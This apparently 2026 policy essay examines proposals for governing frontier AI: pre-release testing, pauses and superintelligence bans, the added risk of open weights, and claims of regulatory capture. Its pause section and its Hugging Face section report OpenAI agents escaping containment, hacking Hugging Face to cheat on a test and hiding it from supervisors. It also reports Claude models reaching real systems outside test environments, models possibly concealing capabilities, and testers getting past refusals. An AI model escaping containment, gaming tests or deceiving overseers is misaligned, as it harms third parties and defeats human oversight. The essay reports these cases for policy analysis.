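The computing threshold lets a developer estimate before training whether the rules will apply. But it could miss a distilled model, since Amodei himself says that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch. The financial thresholds could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic (2026) recognises part of this problem in its detailed framework and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Amodei's July demand to test all "sufficiently capable" models already goes further than the June thresholds.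 Hassabis's benchmarks would catch an efficient model from a small developer, but only if somebody ran them on it.

Anthropic's framework is also more limited than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It requires developers to test their own models and regularly hire independent evaluators to review risk reports that come out at least every six months, but it doesn't require the evaluators to clear each model before release. Lawmakers would have a range of enforcement options. An agency might act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to persuade a court first. In extreme cases, it could make a company restrict a model already in use. Such a restriction could work for a closed model, but once the weights are public, a review a few months later comes too late. The testing before release that Amodei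 called for in July would deal with this better.

OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, was weaker on enforcement. Its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Hassabis would start by having companies voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them would become compulsory. Frontier laboratories would help design the first tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Nadella were among the executives who praised the idea. But companies give up little by supporting a system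 that begins with voluntary reviews.

In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. The complaint is too strong, since a failed model could eventually lose access to the US market and the body could coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis doesn't say what result would justify either step, or what a laboratory should do with a failed model it still runs internally.

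Foreign open-weight models are a harder problem for both plans. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* identifies access to the US market as the only incentive Hassabis offers developers abroad to submit to an American body. A Chinese company could give up that market and still publish its weights. American businesses might then avoid the model, but a criminal could still download it. Amodei saw the same weakness in a ban on Chinese models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because that is in its own interest. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

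## The case for a pause

Amodei and Hassabis would let a laboratory build a model and then test it before release. The pause camp thinks this could be too late, because a capable enough system might do harm while still inside the laboratory, and because failing a test doesn't tell anyone how to make the model safe. Its argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make AI systems far more capable than people safe.
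2. Capabilities are advancing faster than that knowledge.
3. Developers who compete with one another will not stop on their own.
4. Governments must therefore stop them, and must act together.

For the first step, supporters cite incidents during testing in the summer of 2026. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide this, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations from outside test environments.

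These incidents show that developers could not reliably contain systems much weaker than those that worry advocates of a pause, but the problem may still be solvable. Meta traced its incident to a badly configured test, a kind of mistake engineers know how to fix. The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss, because better containment would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

The second step in the argument for a pause is the claim that safety research is falling behind AI capabilities. Researchers can score models on mathematics, coding or hacking, but they have no comparable measure of how close anyone is to controlling a system smarter than its makers. The claim is therefore a judgement, though many researchers share it. AI systems that help with AI research could speed up both kinds of work, and nobody knows which would gain more.

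The heads of two leading laboratories have come close to conceding the third step. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. Because their support depends on others doing the same, neither committed his company to acting first. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

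The fourth step is the weakest. It holds only if governments can enforce a halt and the halt would do less damage than continuing development. People who accept the first three steps still disagree about what governments should stop and for how long.

### Four policies called a pause

| | What triggers it | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-term pause** | A start date | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse | After a set time, such as the six months or more that the 2023 letter asked for |
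| **Conditional pause** | A model crosses a danger threshold in standard tests | A regulator | When the developer shows that the danger will not arise |
| **Indefinite halt under treaty** | The treaty takes effect, usually for training above a computing limit | Member states, which check on one another | When members agree that development can safely resume |
| **Ban on superintelligence only** | A system meets a legal definition of superintelligence, or seems likely to | National regulators, perhaps with an international body later | Never, or when scientists and the public accept that it is safe |

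A fixed-term pause is the easiest kind to explain and to check, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything.

A conditional pause starts later, once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. For example, a regulator might test whether a model can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help, and order a halt once it completes 80 percent of the steps with 80 percent reliability. Supporters argue that waiting gives safety researchers stronger models to study. They also expect less resistance, because few people would defend building a system just shown to be very dangerous, and because nobody has to give up something they are already doing.

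But the rule depends on a reliable test. Companies could train their models to stay just under the threshold, and a model might conceal what it can do. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating in an exercise, which makes that second worry more plausible. Laws also take months or years to come into force, and treaties usually take longer, so a model could cross the threshold before anyone had the power to stop its developer. Some people therefore want governments to start negotiating now over a pause that would begin in a few years.

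### The campaigners' proposals

PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. It proposes an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under its plan, developers could train such systems only if they could guarantee safety, and could deploy them only if the systems had no dangerous capabilities.

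PauseAI calls the pause temporary but gives no end date. If Howard is right that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, the pause would never end. A workable agreement would need to state how much risk is acceptable, as aircraft safety rules do.

Meindertsma cites two treaties as precedents: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. They show that rival states can give up a technology, but manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals, and armies had plenty of other weapons. A government that gave up frontier AI would lose something it expects to be worth far more.

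The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that sets out how a halt could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the testing threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Members would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

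ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, concentrates on superintelligence, but its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* would also restrict weaker systems. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while states set up international institutions. National regulators would license powerful models, and governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment they run in. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without the government's help.

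### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI.

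The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The pause would therefore end when the government was ready, regardless of what researchers had learned about safety. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by approving weak rules.

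Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution.

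The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have covered an ordinary assistant that was only as good as people at many kinds of office work. The press release for the bill as introduced, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Regulators would still have to decide how many domains count as "most", and how to compare a machine with people whose abilities vary widely.

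A ban on a level of ability is also hard to apply, because a developer may discover what a system can do only after training it. The bill would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Read literally, this list could cover existing models, including whichever ones attacked Hugging Face. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, so what it covered would depend heavily on how the department interpreted these terms.

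The permanent ban also goes beyond the pause camp's basic argument that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. That argument justifies waiting until somebody does, but not forbidding superintelligence afterwards. Casar gives another reason for a permanent ban when he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", which even perfect technical control would not prevent. OpenAI, by contrast, has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. This pacing would eventually permit what Sanders wants to outlaw.

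The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters of the bill from OpenAI's safety staff and from Google DeepMind, one of whom called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

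Neither version had left committee by November. Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections, according to HK01, and Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The new Congress should be more receptive, but President Trump could veto the bill. One of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, and the bill requires something close to such licensing.

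### Who would police the computers?

Howard's objection to licensing, that it would mean policing computing power everywhere, seems to apply with more force to a halt.

Pause advocates have a good case that inspectors could enforce a halt for the first few years without monitoring laptops, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that are hard to hide. A universal halt would also avoid part of Howard's complaint, because no company would go on building stronger models for its own use. But the leading companies would keep their advantage, because competitors could not legally train anything better.

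A limit on computing power becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell roughly threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁴ after two years to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines. Some defenders of a long halt reply that governments could also ban improvements in chips and research that makes training more efficient. That would be less intrusive than monitoring every computer, but officials would be deciding what scientists may study and publish. MIRI accepts this drawback in its draft. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at a few percent or more might reasonably accept it too, but someone who thinks the danger is speculative has little reason to.

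Some supporters of a pause would let one closely monitored government project continue while everyone else stopped. This version is the most open to the objection that a pause would concentrate power, because a single state, or a small group of states, would control the only project allowed to build the strongest AI.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Another objection is that a pause on training doesn't stop anyone from making chips. Suppose laboratories would otherwise triple the computing power used to train their largest model every year. People would have time to adjust to a model trained with three times today's computing power, then nine, then 27. After a three-year pause during which data centres kept growing, the first new model could jump straight to 27 times today's computing power. Better training methods developed in the meantime would make the jump larger.

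Little would build up during a six-month pause, so this objection applies mainly to longer pauses. Governments could make the jump more gradual by raising the limit in stages, but that would require an enforcer that stayed in place after the pause ended. A voluntary agreement between laboratories would not provide one.

They could also limit the hardware. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a separate bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates" the moratorium, as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports. On its own, this bill would let laboratories keep training stronger models in the data centres they already have. Together with a training pause, it would deal with much of the problem inside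 the United States, but it would not stop other countries from installing more chips.

### Progress that a training limit would miss

A limit on training operations could also miss improvements that don't come from bigger training runs. Developers can distil a stronger model, retrain an existing one for a particular skill, or give a finished model more time and computing power for each task. They can also run many copies of a model together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and a limit on training would not count the computing power those copies use.

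The Sanders–Casar bill partly addresses this by forbidding modification and fine-tuning during the pause and by banning certain abilities regardless of how a system acquired them. These rules would be hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because officials would be unlikely to find out who was retraining a downloaded copy.

Answering the objection about missed progress strengthens the one about policing. A limit on very large training runs needs few inspectors, but it leaves other routes to progress open. Closing those routes means supervising fine-tuning, research and the everyday running of models, which is much closer to what Howard feared. The narrow limit is easier to defend if it is meant to gain a few years. Supporters of an indefinite halt can't rely on it, and they need to say how much supervision they would accept.

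### What the polls show

Americans tend to favour a pause in polls, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, and asked whether they would support one on "some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent said they would. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults the same month and gave them a neutral option. Fifty-one percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. The YouGov question mentioned prominent supporters but no drawbacks, which probably increased support.

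The Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter and a 2025 statement against superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions and people who never would, so it can't show how many support a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose.

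Some supporters of a conditional pause would rather avoid a mass campaign. They expect a public movement to demand an unconditional stop, because thresholds and test results are hard to explain in a slogan. They also fear that laboratories under public pressure would favour safety work that looks good over work that helps. Campaigners reply that quiet persuasion leaves the decision with companies that have strong reasons to continue. When Amodei proposed legislation in late 2026 to slow AI development, safety experts warned that it would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

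## Do released weights add danger?

The closed camp says that open release spreads dangerous abilities. Supporters of open weights reply that closed models are no safer. Both camps agree that a developer can't recall published weights, so the dispute is about how much harm a release makes possible beyond what would have happened anyway. The answer seems to differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

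### Counting only what a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the extra harm the release causes. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and ten succeed using search engines, textbooks and older AI models. A company then builds a better model. If it sells access and enforces safeguards, 12 attackers succeed. If it publishes the weights, 18 do. Publishing the weights instead of selling access therefore adds six successful attacks. Blaming the release for all 18 wrongly counts ten that would have happened without the new model.

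How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. If a rival had published a nearly equal model a month earlier, 17 attacks might already be succeeding, and the new release would add only one. If hospitals and software companies also used the published weights to stop eight attacks, the release would do more good than harm. But comparing the number of attacks works only when they are of similar size, because one additional engineered pandemic would outweigh thousands of prevented data thefts.

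The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in a July 2024 report, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as internet search. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024, but it can't settle the argument about much stronger ones.

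### How far open models trail

Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test scores into one index. The gap was eight points on that index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are rough. Epoch gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

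The Manhattan Institute's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyberattacks comes from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. On a simulated company network, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

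AISI had measured a longer lag in 2025, but it isn't clear that the gap is closing overall. Epoch estimated the lag across all abilities at about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. Z.ai reported a more favorable result on one test of building software attacks, where GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tried, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

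A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, but AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. But some defenders can't use that time. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Firefox's developers could respond by shipping updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment has fewer options.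 The experiment shows that a published model can do real damage, but it doesn't measure how much of that damage publication added, because an attacker might have got the same help from a closed model whose safeguards missed the request.

### What happens to the safeguards

A closed developer can filter its model's inputs and outputs, and can monitor and ban customers. The only safeguard that comes with published weights is the model's trained refusals, which AISI says people can often reverse easily.

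Testers often didn't need to remove a model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks on software and had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals intact, so its results understate what someone who removed them could obtain.

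Openness explains only part of this. The version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai published helped with attacks, so a closed version with the same training would have helped too unless Z.ai had put filters around it. Openness adds danger because Z.ai can't now add those filters to copies on other people's machines.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. It published the model's cyber scores and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work, and they can keep that rule indefinitely. Two weeks lets defenders start on the most urgent repairs, but it is shorter than the months AISI has in mind.

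Another approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model, as Thinking Machines hopes to do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. These models resisted the retraining far better than models given safeguards after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool.

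This makes filtering a promising safeguard against amateurs, but a weaker one against people who can find the missing documents. It has also worked only on models that are very small by 2026 standards. It suits biology better than computer security, because a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software, and removing that knowledge would ruin the product.

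### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ranked it among the most capable models anywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, but Huang argued on 24 July that open models strengthen safety and that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

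Government testers found that K3's general strength didn't carry over to hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and with the most cyber-capable American models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack** | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| **Tasks on which the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41** | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

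K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

The closed camp was therefore right that K3 added some danger, since it outperformed every earlier open model the institutes had tested. But the results don't support the stronger claim that anyone could now download frontier hacking ability. Supporters of open weights can fairly point to the gap between K3 and the American models, but the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public can't use them in that state. An ordinary attacker chooses between K3 without monitoring and an American model with it, so K3 may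 add more danger than the raw scores suggest.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for K3's uneven abilities. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as Kratsios alleges, Anthropic's filters would have kept most advanced attack techniques out of the training data. If this conjecture is correct, safeguards on closed models also limit what open models can copy, but only until developers train open models for hacking directly. Axios reports that Chinese labs are already fine-tuning their open models for cyber tasks.

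### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face reportedly used a Chinese open model to defend itself in July because American closed models refused its requests. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms most of this and says that the attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

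Two details of the popular version need qualifying. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion that its monitoring system had already detected, and it doesn't say which model that system used. The company also doesn't name the models that refused or say they were American. Fortune (2026) attributes the refusal to a model from a leading US company, and DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable.

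When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know whether the attackers had used a closed model or an open one. OpenAI then confirmed that the attackers were its own models, trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym.

Supporters of open weights drew the boldest conclusions from the incident. Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The incident supports the lesson Hugging Face drew, that a company should keep a capable model it can run itself. But the model used was months behind the frontier, so defenders didn't need the most capable model's weights to be released. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against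 safeguards on hosted models. And one successful investigation isn't enough to establish that open weights generally help defenders more than attackers.

Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called Delangue's claim overstated. He said the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. That may be true of hospitals, but the attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence for it, because the defenders kept pace and the attacking models were closed.

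The incident therefore supports the reply that closed models can be dangerous too. Keeping weights private protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against a developer losing control of its own agents. OpenAI could at least detect the activity itself, and it later paused some of its training. If the model had been downloaded and run elsewhere, its developer could not have monitored the activity.

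Pause advocates correctly cite the break-in as a failure of containment, but it is not direct evidence of whether publishing weights adds danger. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating the machines that run untrusted code and limiting what each stolen credential can open, advice that would apply to any intruder.

Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government in August, Axios reports. "Open-source agent" can refer to the software that directs a model, and that software can often run a closed model too. To count the attack as evidence against open weights, we would need to know which model the agents ran on and whether a closed one would have refused.

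### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the people judging their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

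The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

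This was much less than the models' test scores had suggested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had beaten PhD-level experts on some open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60 percent. In the laboratory, models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells.

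The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless in biology, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Newer models may give better help, and experts may use it better than novices. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, obstacles that would stop many amateurs. One of the trial's funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

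The trial also didn't compare open with closed models. Turning off the filters made the closed models more like published ones, but no group used them with the filters on. The results therefore give a rough idea of how much AI adds beyond internet access, but they don't show whether publishing weights adds anything beyond selling access.

### Measurements that would settle it

For cyberattacks, testers would need to give teams of equal skill one of three tools: the best open model already published, the new model with its refusals removed, or the leading closed models in their public versions. The teams would attack realistic networks with human defenders. The marginal risk would be how much the teams with the new model outperformed the more successful of the other two groups. A second experiment would give the new model to defenders and measure how much faster they found intrusions and repaired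 flaws. Hospitals and small companies should take part, because results from a software company with its own AI staff won't apply to them.

Investigators would also have to record which model was used in real attacks and whether the attackers had removed its safeguards. The case against open weights would weaken if most attackers were getting past the filters on closed services, and strengthen if they moved to each new open model soon after its release. Someone also has to test open models before release, when the results can still affect whether the weights are published. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

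In biology, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and three groups: internet only, a closed model with its filters on, and an open model without safeguards. The difference between the last two would measure what publishing the weights adds. At the completion rates seen in 2025, detecting even a doubling of success would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before. Researchers would need fewer if they chose easier tasks or measured progress through the steps. They should also test people with some biological training, who are more likely to succeed, and check whether filtered models still lack the relevant knowledge when users can search the internet.

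Measuring the benefit to defenders would be harder, because a model might speed up a vaccine's design without speeding up its trials, manufacture or delivery. Researchers could time each stage and compare the total with how quickly a new disease might spread. They would still have to use harmless substitutes for the attack, since no ethical trial could ask novices to make a dangerous virus.

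## Are safety rules a way to shut out competitors?

Lawmakers have to write safety rules before anyone has measured the dangers well, so they rely on people who know the technology. Many of those people work for companies that sell closed models. Critics say these companies use fear to win rules that only they can afford to follow. The accusation combines three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others:

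- the companies don't believe their own warnings;
- the rules they ask for would favour large established firms, whatever the motive;
- the companies make money by warning people.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral motives and people with commercial ones can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to support those politicians. This could happen without either group lying or talking to the other.

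Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed a banking law and the biggest banks kept growing. But big banks had already grown during the crisis by buying failing ones, which weakens his example. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has a commercial interest in light rules.

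R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a more careful version of the argument. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but says their alliance with self-interested firms can still produce rules that favour incumbents, just as if the firms had lobbied for them directly.

### From "fear-mongering" to "a DMV for AI"

David Sacks has made the accusation most persistently. In May 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he said on the *All-In* podcast that job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence were legitimate worries. But he thought Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence to serve an agenda, according to the website Freedom Bunker.

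That October he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys"; his firm had invested in the company, according to Fortune (2025).

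Sacks was less hostile at first to Hassabis's plan for an industry standards body. In July 2026 he listed five conditions for it to work, according to StationLM's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), a podcast summary. By August he was calling it a terrible idea and "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He expected models to wait in line for testing while China pulled ahead, and said the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years.

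Hassabis's plan gives testers up to 30 days, though an understaffed body might take longer. Sacks also said Amodei was behind the plan, but it had support well beyond Anthropic. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the Trump administration. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one, but only two companies build most of the world's large airliners, so an industry can thrive and still be hard to enter.

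In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. He argues that they would earn goodwill by slowing down, but that if they demanded their preferred regulation first, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture.

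Amodei published detailed proposals for legislation on 30 November and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside the company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that they trusted the regulator too much and would let incumbents write the rules (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Sacks said the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious". By his own September standard, the delay should have earned Anthropic some credit. But six weeks is a short time, and he had also found fault with the size of company that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover.

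### Do the companies believe their warnings?

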